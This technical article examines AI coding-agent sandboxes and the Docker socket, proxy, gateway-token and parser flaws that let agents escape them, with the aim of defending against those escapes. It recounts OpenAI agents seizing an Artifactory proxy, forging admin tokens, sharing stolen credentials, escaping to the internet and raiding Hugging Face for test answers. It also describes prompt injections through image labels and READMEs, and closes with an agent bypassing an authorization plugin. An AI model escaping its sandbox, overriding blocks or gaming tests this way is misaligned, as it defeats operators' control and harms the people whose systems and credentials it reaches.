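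In August 2025 a flaw in Docker Desktop, CVE-2025-9074, exposed the API to containers even if the user had not chosen to open a port. Linux containers could reach the API at an address on Docker Desktop's internal network, according to *CVE-2025-9074* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. York University's *Docker Desktop Vulnerability (CVE-2025-9074)* (2025) reports that the API required no authentication there.

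The flaw was present whether or not users turned on the option to expose the daemon on a local port, and whether or not they turned on Enhanced Container Isolation, a Docker Desktop feature that places stricter limits on containers.

Through the API, a hostile container could control other containers, create new ones and manage images. On some systems, such as Docker Desktop for Windows with the WSL backend, which uses Windows' built-in support for Linux, it could also mount the host's drive, according to INCIBE. The flaw is rated critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-34057 · Docker · Docker Desktop* (2025) lists all versions before 4.44.3 as affected, so updating to that version or later fixes the flaw.

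A review of the container's configuration would not have revealed this route, because the container had no suspicious mount and did not need to be privileged. A connection test from inside the sandbox would have been more useful, since it shows directly whether the API is reachable. Cutting off the container's network, as OpenClaw does by default for its sandbox containers, should have blocked this route. But many coding agents need to download packages, so their operators would have to block the daemon's address specifically or send all traffic through a proxy that permits only approved destinations.

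### Process sandboxes and local daemons

Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that can run commands directly on a developer's Mac, in a process sandbox rather than a container. The operating system checks what a command tries to do against a list of rules, called a profile, and blocks anything the profile doesn't allow. All three products use profiles that deny everything by default and then permit what the agent needs. This is the more careful approach, but the profile covers only the sandboxed process and any programs it starts, not a daemon that was already running.

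In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security reported that an agent could get around all three sandboxes through Docker Desktop. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that Docker Desktop had to be running, and the sandbox had to let the agent start programs, read files outside the project and access the network. The agent needed network access because macOS treats a connection to a local socket as a network operation, so the permission that let the agent download a package also let it contact Docker.

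The profiles limited where the agent could write, but they did not apply to Docker Desktop's virtual machine. Through the daemon, the agent could read and change files in the user's home directory, including SSH keys and other credentials. Such changes could also cause code to run outside the sandbox later.

In his demonstrations, Lisichkin gave the agents explicit instructions. He argues that the same instructions would also work as a prompt injection, hidden in a README file or a code comment. This is plausible because the sandbox applies the same rules whoever wrote the instructions, but an attacker would also have to get the model to follow them.

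Lisichkin sent essentially the same finding to all three vendors, and each answered differently. The following account of their reasoning comes from his report.

Cursor treated the escape as a vulnerability and rated it high severity. It agreed that the sandbox should not reach the Docker socket and released a fix, after which Lisichkin could no longer reproduce the escape. Cursor's response reflects the user's point of view. By default, Cursor runs commands automatically inside its sandbox, but users have to turn on network access separately. Someone who does so probably wants the agent to download packages, and has no reason to expect that it will also gain access to the whole home directory.

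OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended. It paid Lisichkin for the report but classified it as informational and declined to assign a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It explained that the escape depended on the user's configuration and environment and did not affect every session. It also said that in Codex's current permissions model, a proxy blocks access to any local socket that the active profile does not explicitly allow.

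OpenAI has a good argument if users have to allow the Docker socket by name, because that is much the same choice as mounting the socket in a container, although the product should explain what access this grants. The argument is weaker for the configuration that Lisichkin describes, in which he turned on general network access without naming the socket. The safety of an installation therefore depends on its permissions model, which an administrator should check before turning on network access.

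The Gemini CLI team replied that it did not consider the finding a bug because its documentation already described the risks. A warning protects only users who read it and remember that Docker Desktop is running, and it does not stop the agent. Documentation is a reasonable place to explain the limits of an optional sandbox, and no vendor can anticipate every program on a developer's computer, but Docker is a common one.

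Lisichkin recommends judging a sandbox by the daemons it can reach as well as by the system calls it blocks. For the longer term, he suggests human approval and stronger isolation, such as real containers or gVisor (a program that handles a sandbox's system calls in place of the host's kernel). A container would prevent access to the Docker socket only if nobody mounted the socket into it. For existing process sandboxes, a more direct fix is to control access to local sockets separately from access to the internet, as OpenAI says Codex now does.

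## Gateways, the credentials they hold and the tokens that open them

An agent in a sandbox without the Docker socket still needs outside services. A gateway can hold the credentials for those services, but the agent's container then needs a token to authorize its requests to the gateway. The operator must therefore protect both the credentials and the token.

### How a credential-injecting proxy handles a request

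Suppose the agent fixing the web application needs to read a bug report through GitHub's API, which requires a token. The operator gives the token to a credential-injecting proxy on the host and keeps it out of the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox with such a proxy. The sandbox runs each job in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The microVM has no network card, so every connection has to go through the host.

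The request leaves the sandbox with either no credential or a placeholder. The placeholder helps because many programs won't send a request without something to use as a key. In Tracekit Box, the placeholder is a short label followed by 32 hexadecimal digits, and an outside service would not accept it.

Programs usually read the proxy's address from environment variables. Anthropic notes that some programs ignore these variables. One example is Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser and whose built-in `fetch` function ignores them by default. In a sandbox with no other route out, such a program fails to connect. If the sandbox also has a direct route, the program's traffic bypasses the proxy and its checks.

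Tracekit Box's proxy then uses the host to look up the destination server's address. It refuses private addresses, the host's own addresses and those of cloud metadata services, from which a cloud machine can obtain its credentials. It connects to the same address it checked, because otherwise an attacker who controls a domain could change its address between the check and the connection. If the operator has not listed the destination, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.

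The proxy has to change the request to add the secret, but most services use HTTPS, so an ordinary proxy can only relay encrypted data that it cannot read or change. A credential-injecting proxy can end the sandbox's encrypted connection itself, add the secret and open a second encrypted connection to the service. This works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificates. Tracekit Box creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and restricts it to the hosts that receive secrets, so nobody can use its certificates to impersonate any other site.

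Anthropic describes two ways to avoid this decryption. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can send unencrypted model requests to a local proxy, which encrypts them on the way out. For other services, an MCP server can forward the request outside the sandbox, as in Anthropic's Git example.

Once it has approved the destination, Tracekit Box replaces the placeholder with the real token, but only in one header and only for the exact hosts to which the operator has bound the secret. GitHub's API then receives an ordinary authenticated request. If Tracekit Box finds the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read, it blocks the request and records the attempt.

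The response can also expose the token, because some services repeat parts of the request in it. Tracekit Box therefore removes the token from responses when it appears as plain text or in one of four common encodings. A service that returned it in another form would still reveal it.

Ghosh reports that the system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks. In one, the proxy inserted a secret for the right host and blocked it in the wrong header. Automated tests with malformed input found nine errors, which the project has fixed. The developer ran these tests on a first version, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than that it would resist a determined attacker.

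### Stealing a credential and using it

The proxy prevents code in the sandbox from copying the credential but not from using it, because the proxy adds the credential to any request that meets its rules. An attacker who controls the agent can read all the repositories that the credential covers and, if the credential permits it, change or delete them.

Preventing token theft is still worthwhile, because a stolen token works from anywhere. An attacker who can use the token only through the proxy has to keep control of the sandbox, can send the token only to approved destinations, and may leave a record in the proxy's log. This access ends when the operator stops the sandbox.

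The same distinction applies to SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines and to push code. If an SSH agent (a program that holds these keys) is running on the host, Docker's sandbox product forwards its socket into the microVM. Programs in the microVM can then request signatures, but the private keys stay on the host. A hostile program can therefore log in as the user wherever the network policy lets it connect, for as long as the sandbox runs.

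A proxy also cannot identify which program in the sandbox sent a request. GitHub warns that its API proxy "should not be treated as a separate caller-authentication boundary". If the agent installs a malicious package, that package can send prompts to the model just as the agent can, and the organisation pays for them.

A flaw in Ask Gordon, the AI assistant in Docker Desktop and Docker's command-line client, let attackers use an MCP gateway without stealing credentials. The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution* (2026) reports that an attacker could hide instructions in a label, which is descriptive text attached to a container image. When a user asked Gordon about the image, Gordon followed the instructions and sent a request to the gateway, which ran the requested tools without further checks.

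On the command line, the tools could run commands with the user's Docker rights. In Docker Desktop the assistant had read-only permissions, so an attacker could only collect information such as lists of containers and mounted directories. The attacker didn't need to obtain a password or token in either case, and the damage depended on what the tools were allowed to do. Docker fixed the flaw in version 4.50.0 in November 2025.

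The most dependable way to limit how a credential can be used is to give it few rights. An experiment at Stony Brook University suggests that this also makes the credential less attractive to thieves. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis published 300 container images containing decoy keys, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). Attackers emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but nobody made a paid model request with a restricted one.

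The operator has to get the narrower credential from the service that issues it. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) acknowledges that the company's sandboxes cannot narrow a credential that another system issued. A proxy that reads requests can partly compensate by refusing some of them, for example by letting the agent read issues but not delete repositories. The proxy's developers must then know the service's API well enough to recognise every request that deletes something.

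### When the proxy sends the secret to the wrong host

A credential-injecting proxy can also leak the secret. In Docker's sandbox product, a proxy on the host adds the credentials, and Docker states that their raw values never enter the microVM. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy could still send the credentials to an attacker's server. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affects versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, according to PCQuest.

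The flaw concerns kits, which are packages that set up a sandbox for a particular agent. A kit specifies networking and credentials as well as software (Docker release notes, 2026), so its publisher can influence where the proxy sends a key.

The Chinese news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* (IT之家) explains the cause. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, not whether the domain was still the same. If an update to the kit named a different server, the proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer.

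Thirteen built-in services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, shared the faulty code. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test credential. PCQuest notes that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

The key went directly from the host to the attacker, so the microVM's isolation did not fail. The proxy acted as a confused deputy because it used its own access to the key on behalf of a kit whose new destination nobody had approved.

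Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The proxy must now respect the destinations that the developer approved, which are listed separately for API keys and OAuth credentials (those a service issues after a user logs in). If a credential has no approved destination, Docker treats it as missing. Developers who used third-party kits with an affected version should also consider replacing their keys, because updating does not invalidate a key that has already leaked.

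A key leak may be hard to detect. IT之家 reports that the policy log showed that Docker had allowed the connection, but not that the proxy had added a key. A log should therefore record each use of a secret separately from the connection. Tracekit Box does this by recording the secret's name and the host that received it, but never its value.

Binding a secret to exact hosts is the right fix for this flaw, and Tracekit Box does not accept wildcards in the binding. Code in the sandbox can still send any data to an approved host, as Ghosh acknowledges. Some hosts also fetch things for their callers. Ghosh's example is the public Go package proxy, which could relay workspace data to another server.

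A proxy should also protect its own secrets. Endor Labs' *GHSA-g936-7jqj-mwv8* describes how TSDProxy forwarded its internal authentication token to the services behind it, which could then use the token to access the proxy's management API. Before forwarding a request, a gateway should remove any credential that the next server does not need.

### What a token proves to the gateway

A gateway that serves several sandboxes usually identifies the caller by a bearer token. A valid token proves only that the caller has a copy of it, not which program sent the request, whether the user wanted it sent, or even whether the caller is still inside the container.

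The agent program needs the token, so the token has to be somewhere in the container. It is often in an environment variable, which every program the agent starts inherits by default, including package installation scripts. If it is in a file, any process running as the same user can read it. Keeping it only in memory helps little if another process in the container can become root.

Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a flaw in the sandboxes the company rents out. A process in the sandbox held the customer's API credential in memory. Daytona's default system image let any user become root without a password, so anyone with a shell in the sandbox could read the credential and impersonate the account that had started the sandbox. Customers who used their own images without root access were not exposed in this way. Daytona fixed the flaw on the day a researcher reported it.

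The credential in that case represented the customer's account, so it could do more than the sandbox needed. A token that identified only the sandbox would have given an attacker little access beyond what the shell already allowed.

An operator can run the agent program and its commands as different users, so that a test script cannot read the agent's token. This helps against a malicious package but not against prompt injection, where the agent program itself makes the harmful request. Some gateways use no token and accept any caller that can reach their address or open their socket, so all processes in the container have the same access. Any gateway should give a container only the rights that the operator would give to the least trusted program in it.

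### What a token is worth when the gateway holds the Docker socket

Suppose a gateway starts tools for an agent in separate containers. The gateway has access to the Docker socket, and the agent's container holds a bearer token for the gateway. A malicious package finds the token and uses it to send the gateway a request. The token's value to the attacker depends on which parts of the new container the caller can choose.

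| What the caller can choose | What the token gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| A tool from a fixed list | Whatever the listed tools do |
| The tool and its arguments | The same tools, used on any repository, file or address the arguments can name |
| The image | Any program, in a new container with the network access and secrets the gateway assigns |
| The mounts | Root on the host |

If the gateway starts only containers on a fixed list, it chooses the image, the arguments and the mounts. An attacker who steals the token can run the project's approved test database or search tool, perhaps many times, which may waste money and memory. The agent could already do this, so the theft matters little while the attacker is in the sandbox.

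The value of a gateway token is harder to judge when the gateway's tools take arguments. If a tool copies whichever Git repository an argument names, an attacker may be able to copy any repository that the gateway's credential can read. If the gateway joins the arguments into a single command line for Docker, Docker may also interpret part of an argument as a Docker option. This is a form of parser disagreement, in which the component that checks a request and the one that carries it out interpret it differently.

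A caller who can choose the container image can run any program in the new container. If the gateway leaves Docker's default restrictions on, this does not yet give the caller control of the host. But the container may have better network access than the agent's, and it may receive secrets that the gateway intended for a trusted tool. A caller who was only allowed to use a credential through that tool could then steal it.

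If the caller can choose the mounts or request a privileged container, the token gives an attacker as much power as the Docker socket. Replacing the token every few minutes would not help much, since an attacker needs only one successful request.

A reviewer of such a gateway should therefore examine the fields a caller can set before looking at how the gateway issues tokens. Good token handling limits who can make a request and for how long, but it doesn't make a dangerous request safe.

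### How agents took over OpenAI's package proxy

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly took advantage of a gateway that the company had provided for installing packages. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, in training runs and in tests of their ability to attack computer systems. The gateway was an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package proxy, which downloaded packages from public registries for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, many workloads used the same Artifactory credential.

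The agents first used the shared credential without exploiting a flaw. In May, one agent could not find a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they later used Artifactory as a message board to exchange methods and stolen credentials.

By 26 May agents had also found a request-forgery flaw in Artifactory, which let them make it send requests to addresses they chose. The containers had no direct internet access but Artifactory did, so the agents could reach the internet through it. On 12 June they used the same kind of flaw to reach an interface that Artifactory offered only to programs on its own machine.

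The second flaw concerned administrator rights. Artifactory uses tokens that contain a statement of the holder's rights and a signature made with the server's secret key. Anyone can edit the statement, but the signature then no longer matches, and a server that checks it will reject the token. An older Artifactory endpoint for refreshing tokens exchanged an old token for a new one without verifying the old token's signature.

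On 26 June an agent submitted a forged token that claimed administrator rights and received a properly signed one in return. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-65616 and gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10. The agents then created their own administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on Artifactory.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the test and the message board, but the responders on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Over the next day, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the kinds of request agents could make.

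These repairs held for about two days, until agents reached the internet through Artifactory again on 8 July. The next day an agent gained root access on the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent used other flaws in Artifactory to get out. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

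OpenAI's dates show that the agents used the refresh flaw in June and that it had already been repaired when they escaped in July. The gateway was therefore still exploitable after OpenAI had blocked the known attack. GitLab's account instead presents the request-forgery and refresh flaws as the two steps of the July escape.

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of its public products, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one trained to be highly persistent. An ordinary coding agent is therefore less likely to attack its package proxy unprompted, but an attacker who controlled one would have the same reasons to try.

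### Tokens that expire, and rights the server looks up

Giving each sandbox its own short-lived token removes the need for a shared credential. The gateway can then identify which sandbox made a request and revoke one sandbox's token without stopping the others. If the software supports it, the gateway can also hide each sandbox's files from the rest. Unless those files are hidden, agents with separate tokens could still have left each other notes.

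Separate tokens would not have stopped the refresh flaw, because a single agent with one valid token could exploit it. Removing a credential also does little if the gateway serves callers that have none. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, agents obtained tokens valid for a year through a different route that required no login. They tried to use these tokens to gain administrator rights but failed.

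The Stony Brook experiment suggests that expiry protects only against delayed misuse. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the decoy keys for Amazon's cloud that the researchers first published were in use within a minute, and 93% within five minutes. A one-hour lifetime would not have prevented that. But some OpenAI keys went almost unused for weeks, until someone spent one account's whole balance in less than a day, about a month after the researchers had last published a key. The researchers suspect that thieves had sold the keys in the meantime. Keys that expired after an hour would have been useless by then.

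The damage a temporary credential can do also depends on its permissions. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, had two flaws in a helper that installs packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that researchers at BeyondTrust used the first to run commands in the sandbox and read the temporary credentials of its assigned role, although the virtual machine's isolation held. BeyondTrust recommends assigning no role when the code does not need Amazon's services.

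Short-lived credentials expire during long tasks, a drawback Docker also mentions. Something then has to renew them, and renewal was the function that failed in Artifactory. The orchestrator or a proxy on the host can renew the token and pass the new one into the sandbox, so code there never needs to reach the refresh endpoint.

Storing each token's rights on the gateway addresses the refresh flaw more directly. The token is then only a long random string, with no statement of rights for an agent to forge. The gateway looks up what each string permits. If an agent edits the string, the gateway finds no record and refuses the request.

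Proper signature checks would also have prevented the flaw, and they don't require the server to look up a token for each request. But a signed token is safe only while the signing key is secret. On 13 July agents ran code on Artifactory and took its key. On 19 July agents in a separate test found the key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read, and used it to make a new administrator token. A server that also looked up each token should have rejected the new token because the server had never issued it.

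A gateway that looks up rights in its records relies on those records being correct. An attacker who can run code on the gateway may be able to change them, and an administrator may have entered too many rights. The lookup also doesn't stop someone from using a genuine token that belongs to another sandbox.

### Tokens bound to a key

Two internet specifications protect against the use of copied tokens by requiring the caller to prove that it also holds a private key. In RFC 8705, published in 2020, the client opens the encrypted connection with its own certificate, and the token is tied to a fingerprint of that certificate. The server refuses the request if the fingerprint doesn't match the certificate on the connection.

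RFC 9449, published in 2023, ties the token to a key without requiring a client certificate. For each request, the client signs a short statement that includes the request's method and address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The server checks the signature against the key named in the token. Someone who intercepts a token and a signed statement cannot use them for a different request, and a server can refuse a statement it has seen before.

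On 10 July, one of the agents in the incident found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in other tests could use them. If Hugging Face had bound the credentials to private keys, the copies would have been useless without those keys.

Binding a token to a key does not help if the attacker is in the same container as the key. A malicious package may be able to read the key or get a signature from the program that holds it, just as it can with a forwarded SSH agent. The operator can move the key to a proxy outside the container, but code in the container can still use the token through the proxy. Under RFC 8705, the operator has to move the key if a proxy terminates the TLS connection, because the service sees the proxy's certificate instead of the client's.

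Binding tokens to a key would not have fixed the refresh endpoint either, because the link to the key is part of the signed token. An endpoint that does not verify the signature might accept a forged link as readily as forged rights.

### Fewer routes into the gateway and out of it

Build programs that only download packages do not need a gateway's administrative functions. GitLab recommends blocking the administrative API, the configuration routes and the token-refresh route for such clients. Blocking these would have stopped the agents from reaching the refresh endpoint even before anyone knew about its flaw.

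Other gateways have had similar flaws. Docker's vulnerability database describes a proxy that let any logged-in user run code on it by changing its configuration. The fix was to require an administrator role. Docker's *CVE-2026-40217* describes a function that ran customers' Python code in an unsafe sandbox inside the proxy. The entry's advice for operators who cannot update immediately is to block requests to that function's address before they reach the proxy.

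A list of blocked routes has the same weakness as OpenClaw's list of forbidden mounts. OpenAI blocked the token routes that agents had used in June, and in July agents used others. A list of permitted routes would be safer here too, although it is more work to maintain for a proxy that serves many package formats. It would still not stop every attack. On 13 July agents took control of Artifactory through its handling of Ruby packages, which is part of a package proxy's ordinary work.

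A filter in front of the gateway also checks only requests from outside. If a request-forgery flaw lets a caller make the gateway send requests to itself, as agents did on 12 June, those requests bypass the filter. Functions that accept local callers should still require a credential.

Limiting the gateway's own outbound connections addresses the request-forgery flaw. GitLab observes that if a sandbox can take over a service on its allowlist, it can reach whatever that service can reach. It therefore recommends that a package proxy connect only to the registries it serves. Firewall rules outside the proxy have to enforce this limit, or an attacker who takes over the proxy can remove it. Such rules would have blocked a forged request to an arbitrary website, and the same connection from a fully compromised Artifactory.

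The registries themselves remain reachable. An attacker may be able to publish a package there containing instructions or stolen data, if the proxy has or can be given a credential to publish. A firewall that examines only web traffic may also leave other channels open. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes such a gap in Docker's sandboxes, where the allowlist did not apply to DNS, the system that turns domain names into addresses. A program could encode data in the names it looked up, and the host would pass them on. According to MITRE's record, the flaw affected versions from 0.13.0 until 0.33.0. Tracekit Box avoids this channel because programs in its microVM cannot make DNS queries.

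GitLab also recommends monitoring the package proxy. Its normal traffic is so uniform that long connections, large uploads or calls to administrative routes stand out. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June, more than a week before the outage. Such an alert is useful only if the people who receive it have the authority and instructions to stop the workload. For its most severe alerts about model behaviour, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

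JFrog has fixed several of the flaws. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the environment where its agents run. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and restricts network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, so that a compromised service alone should not provide a way out.

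## How parsing bugs in trusted components become privileges

Limits on a gateway's routes and connections do not help if the gateway misreads a request that it is supposed to handle. One component reads the request to check it, and another reads it again to carry it out. If they interpret it differently, the first can approve one operation while the second performs another. This is parser disagreement, also called a parser differential. Ali and Smith's *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* explains that it is hard to detect because the code that interprets input is difficult to separate from the rest of a large program, two parsers are difficult to prove equivalent, and each component may seem free of bugs when examined alone.

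### The condition a check has to meet

Call the component that checks a request the guard, and the one that carries it out the executor. When a request r arrives, the guard reads it as the operation G(r), and the executor performs the operation E(r). The policy is a set P of permitted operations, and the guard lets r through if G(r) is in P. The policy is safe only if this condition holds:

```
for every request r:  if G(r) is in P, then E(r) is in P
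```

G(r) and E(r) do not have to be equal. A guard that mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one refuses it, which is a nuisance but doesn't break the policy. Mistaking a dangerous request for a harmless one does break it, and one such request is enough because the attacker chooses what to send. The condition can therefore fail even if the guard and the executor agree on every request that ordinary clients send.

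The condition applies only to requests that pass through the guard, and it does not help if the policy P itself permits something dangerous.

Most requests to the Engine API contain JSON, a text format in which each value has a name. Suppose a policy forbids privileged containers, and a request includes the privileged setting twice, first off and then on. If the guard uses the first value and the executor uses the last, the guard approves an ordinary container but the executor creates a privileged one. The security company Bishop Fox surveyed 49 JSON parsers and found many such inconsistencies, partly because the official specification gives only open-ended guidance on repeated names and on numbers.

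Docker's daemon uses the standard JSON parser of the Go programming language. *encoding/json* (2016), a report in Go's public issue tracker, points out that this parser accepts repeated names and ignores their capitalisation. A guard that looks for one exact spelling of a setting's name could therefore miss another spelling that the daemon accepts. Docker's documentation for developers of such guards, *Access authorization plugin*, warns that a plugin must decode JSON exactly as the daemon does.

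Attackers can use these differences in practice. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) reports that the company's consultants repeatedly used unexpected behaviour in Go's JSON, XML and YAML parsers to get past login and permission checks in clients' systems. It also connects such behaviour to CVE-2020-16250, a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication in HashiCorp Vault, which stores secrets for other programs.

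### Why a small mistake can give full control

Many well-known security flaws involve memory corruption, in which malformed input overwrites part of a program's memory and lets an attacker run code there. Go prevents most of these errors, but not parser disagreement, in which two components interpret the same request differently. An attacker can exploit such a disagreement without taking over the daemon. Once the only component that could have refused the request approves it, the daemon acts as a confused deputy and carries out the valid request with its usual root rights.

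A trivial mistake can therefore do great damage. For example, according to Docker's release notes, CVE-2026-33997 let an attacker partly bypass the validation of the privileges that a Docker plugin receives when a user installs it. Debian, a Linux distribution that maintains its own patched version of Docker, named its patch for the flaw after an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one item too many or too few.

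What an attacker gains depends on the executor's rights. If a guard misreads a request to the Docker daemon, the attacker may get root on the host, whereas a misread request to a service that can only list public packages gives them only a list of packages. Omitting a check can have the same result as misreading a request, as with OpenClaw's unvalidated mounts and Artifactory's unverified token signatures.

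### The request body that Docker's plugins did not receive

An administrator can limit what callers can ask the Docker daemon to do by installing an authorization plugin. Before the daemon acts on a request, it sends the plugin a copy of the request's method, address, headers and body, and the plugin allows or denies the request. If there are several plugins, all of them must allow the request. When a caller asks for a new container, the body specifies the image, the mounts and the privileged setting.

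Code in the daemon prepares this copy, so G depends on that code as well as on the plugin. A plugin can correctly interpret everything it receives and still approve a forbidden request if the daemon left something out of the copy.

Goff's *Don't dump authz request when body is too large* limited the body that the daemon copies to 1 MB, presumably to avoid holding large uploads in memory. If a body exceeded the limit, the plugin received none of it, but the daemon still processed the request. Levin's *Fix #20508* repaired a bug that had corrupted large bodies and added a check that the declared length was greater than zero. Levin noted that an attacker could still modify the declared length.

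Before the later repairs, a single line of Docker's source code checked whether the body's length was zero or too large. In either case, the daemon did not copy the body but still consulted the plugin, and continued if the plugin approved. One of Docker's automated tests required this behaviour for large bodies, checking that the copy of a message twice the permitted size had a length of zero. The test could confirm that the copying code worked as intended, but not that the daemon would refuse a forbidden request of that size.

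In 2018 the check for zero turned out to be exploitable. According to Docker's advisory, a request that declared a length of zero reached the plugin without its body. A plugin that did not deny such requests by default might approve one, and the daemon would then act on a body the plugin had never received.

Hyde (2018) fixed this flaw in November 2018, and Docker released the fix in Engine 18.09.1 in January 2019. openSUSE's developers later filed the patch under the flaw's 2024 number, *CVE-2024-41110*. The patch also changed how the authorization check read addresses. The old code withheld the body of login requests from plugins, and it recognised these requests only by the last characters of the address. Those characters do not always determine which operation the daemon performs, so the patch added proper validation of the path. It also fixed the handling of full URLs, where the daemon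 dropped the host name and the result no longer matched what the authorization check had read.

Docker left the fix out of version 19.03 and later releases and did not notice until April 2024. Hyde's patch included tests that could have revealed the regression, but the later versions presumably lacked those too, since they were part of the same patch. Docker released new patches for the flaw, CVE-2024-41110, on 23 July 2024. OSV's *GHSA-v23v-6jw2-98fq* (2024) rates it critical, at 9.9 out of 10.

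### The oversized body and the fail-closed repair

The 2024 patches corrected the handling of empty request bodies but not of large ones. OSV's *GHSA-x744-4wpc-v9h2* (2026), an advisory from Moby, the open-source project behind Docker Engine, calls the fix incomplete. A caller could still make the daemon consult a plugin without passing on the body, by sending one that was too large. The plugin might then allow a request that it would otherwise have denied. The flaw, CVE-2026-34040, affects only installations with plugins that base their decisions on the body. OSV rates its severity 8.8 (high) and considers the base likelihood of an attack low.

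The two severity scores differ only because the 2024 rating is for an attacker who can reach the API over a network, while the 2026 rating is for one with local access. An agent with a mounted socket has local access, and the possible damage to the host is the same.

*One Megabyte to Root* (Tokarev, 2026), a report for the security company Cyera, traces the flaw through the source code of Engine 27.5.1. If a request declared a length of 1 MB or more, the daemon did not copy the body for the plugin. If the client sent the body in pieces without declaring its length, as HTTP allows, the daemon began to copy it but discarded the copy on reaching the limit. The message to the plugin had no field for reporting that a body had been omitted, so the plugin could not distinguish these requests from requests without a body.

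The table below shows what happens to a request for a privileged container if the plugin forbids such containers but approves requests without a body.

| Docker Engine version | Size of the body | What the plugin received | What the daemon did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.03 until the 2024 patches | Any size, with a declared length of zero | No body | Created the container |
| Before 29.3.1 | About 100 bytes | The whole body | Refused the request |
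| Before 29.3.1 | 2 MB | No body | Created the container |
| 29.3.1 and later | Up to 4 MB | The whole body | Refuses the request |
| 29.3.1 and later | More than 4 MB | Nothing, because the daemon does not consult it | Refuses the request |

Tokarev claims that the bypass works against every plugin that examines request bodies. He tested only a demonstration plugin, but the claim is mostly sound because the daemon dropped the body before any plugin could examine it. The bypass defeated rules about images, mounts, capabilities and the commands a caller could run in an existing container. However, a plugin that refused to create a container without a body would have been safe, and Tokarev suggests this rule until operators can update. He objects to denying every request without a body because that would block legitimate ones, such as health checks, but a plugin can limit the rule to operations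 that need a body.

Docker fixed the bug in version 29.3.1, released on 25 March 2026, by making the check fail closed, so the daemon refuses a request if it cannot complete the check. If a JSON body exceeds the size limit, the daemon now returns an error before it consults the plugin or acts on the request. Docker also raised the limit to 4 MB, which reduces the number of legitimate requests that the daemon rejects. The higher limit alone would not have closed the gap, because an attacker could have sent a larger body.

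Tokarev's advice to treat any version below 29.3.1 as vulnerable is right for Docker's own releases but not for every Linux distribution's packages. Debian added both the new limit and the refusal to its package of version 26.1.5, so a Debian administrator has to check the package's full version, including Debian's suffix.

Finding out whether someone has used the flaw is harder. Tokarev recommends searching the daemon's log for a warning that it skipped a large body, but finding none does not rule out an attack. By his account of the code, the daemon wrote that warning only in the function that read the body and then discarded it. A request that declared its full length never reached this function, so it should have left no warning. He also recommends looking for privileged containers and unexpected host mounts. This check does not depend on how the request declared its length, but it can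 miss containers that the attacker has since deleted.

Even after the repair, plugins cannot check everything the daemon does. Docker warns that they still receive only JSON bodies, although the daemon also acts on bodies of other types. They do not check gRPC calls, another kind of request the daemon accepts. When a caller opens an interactive session in a container, the plugin checks the opening request but none of the data that follows. Plugins can inspect the daemon's responses, but streamed output may reach the client before the plugin examines it. Docker therefore tells developers to filter secrets from such output in a separate layer.

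### Whether an agent could have used the flaw

Tokarev describes how an attacker could exploit the 2026 flaw through an agent. In this scenario, a company runs OpenClaw in a Docker Sandbox on a cloud server. It mounts the host's Docker socket in the sandbox so that the agent can start test databases, and it relies on an authorization plugin to forbid privileged containers and host mounts. A developer asks the agent to set up a project from GitHub, and instructions hidden in the project make the agent run a script. The script sends an oversized request, gets a container with access to the host's whole file system, and copies cloud credentials and SSH keys.

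This scenario does not match Docker Sandboxes as Docker documents them. Each sandbox is a microVM with its own Docker Engine, which has no connection to the host's daemon. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM, so creating a privileged container there would gain it little. The private Engine also meets the need for Docker that, according to Tokarev, makes mounting the socket standard practice.

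The scenario is realistic for an ordinary container with the host's socket mounted, which some agent tools use. The host must also have an unpatched Engine and a plugin that examines request bodies but approves requests that have no body. If the host has no plugin, the script can request a privileged container directly. The flaw therefore matters most to operators who knew the socket was dangerous and had tried to restrict it.

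In a second version of the scenario, nobody attacks the company. A developer asks the agent to investigate servers that run out of memory. The agent needs a configuration file on the host, but the plugin blocks it from mounting the file's directory. The agent then reads Docker's source code, notices the size limit and sends a request that exceeds it.

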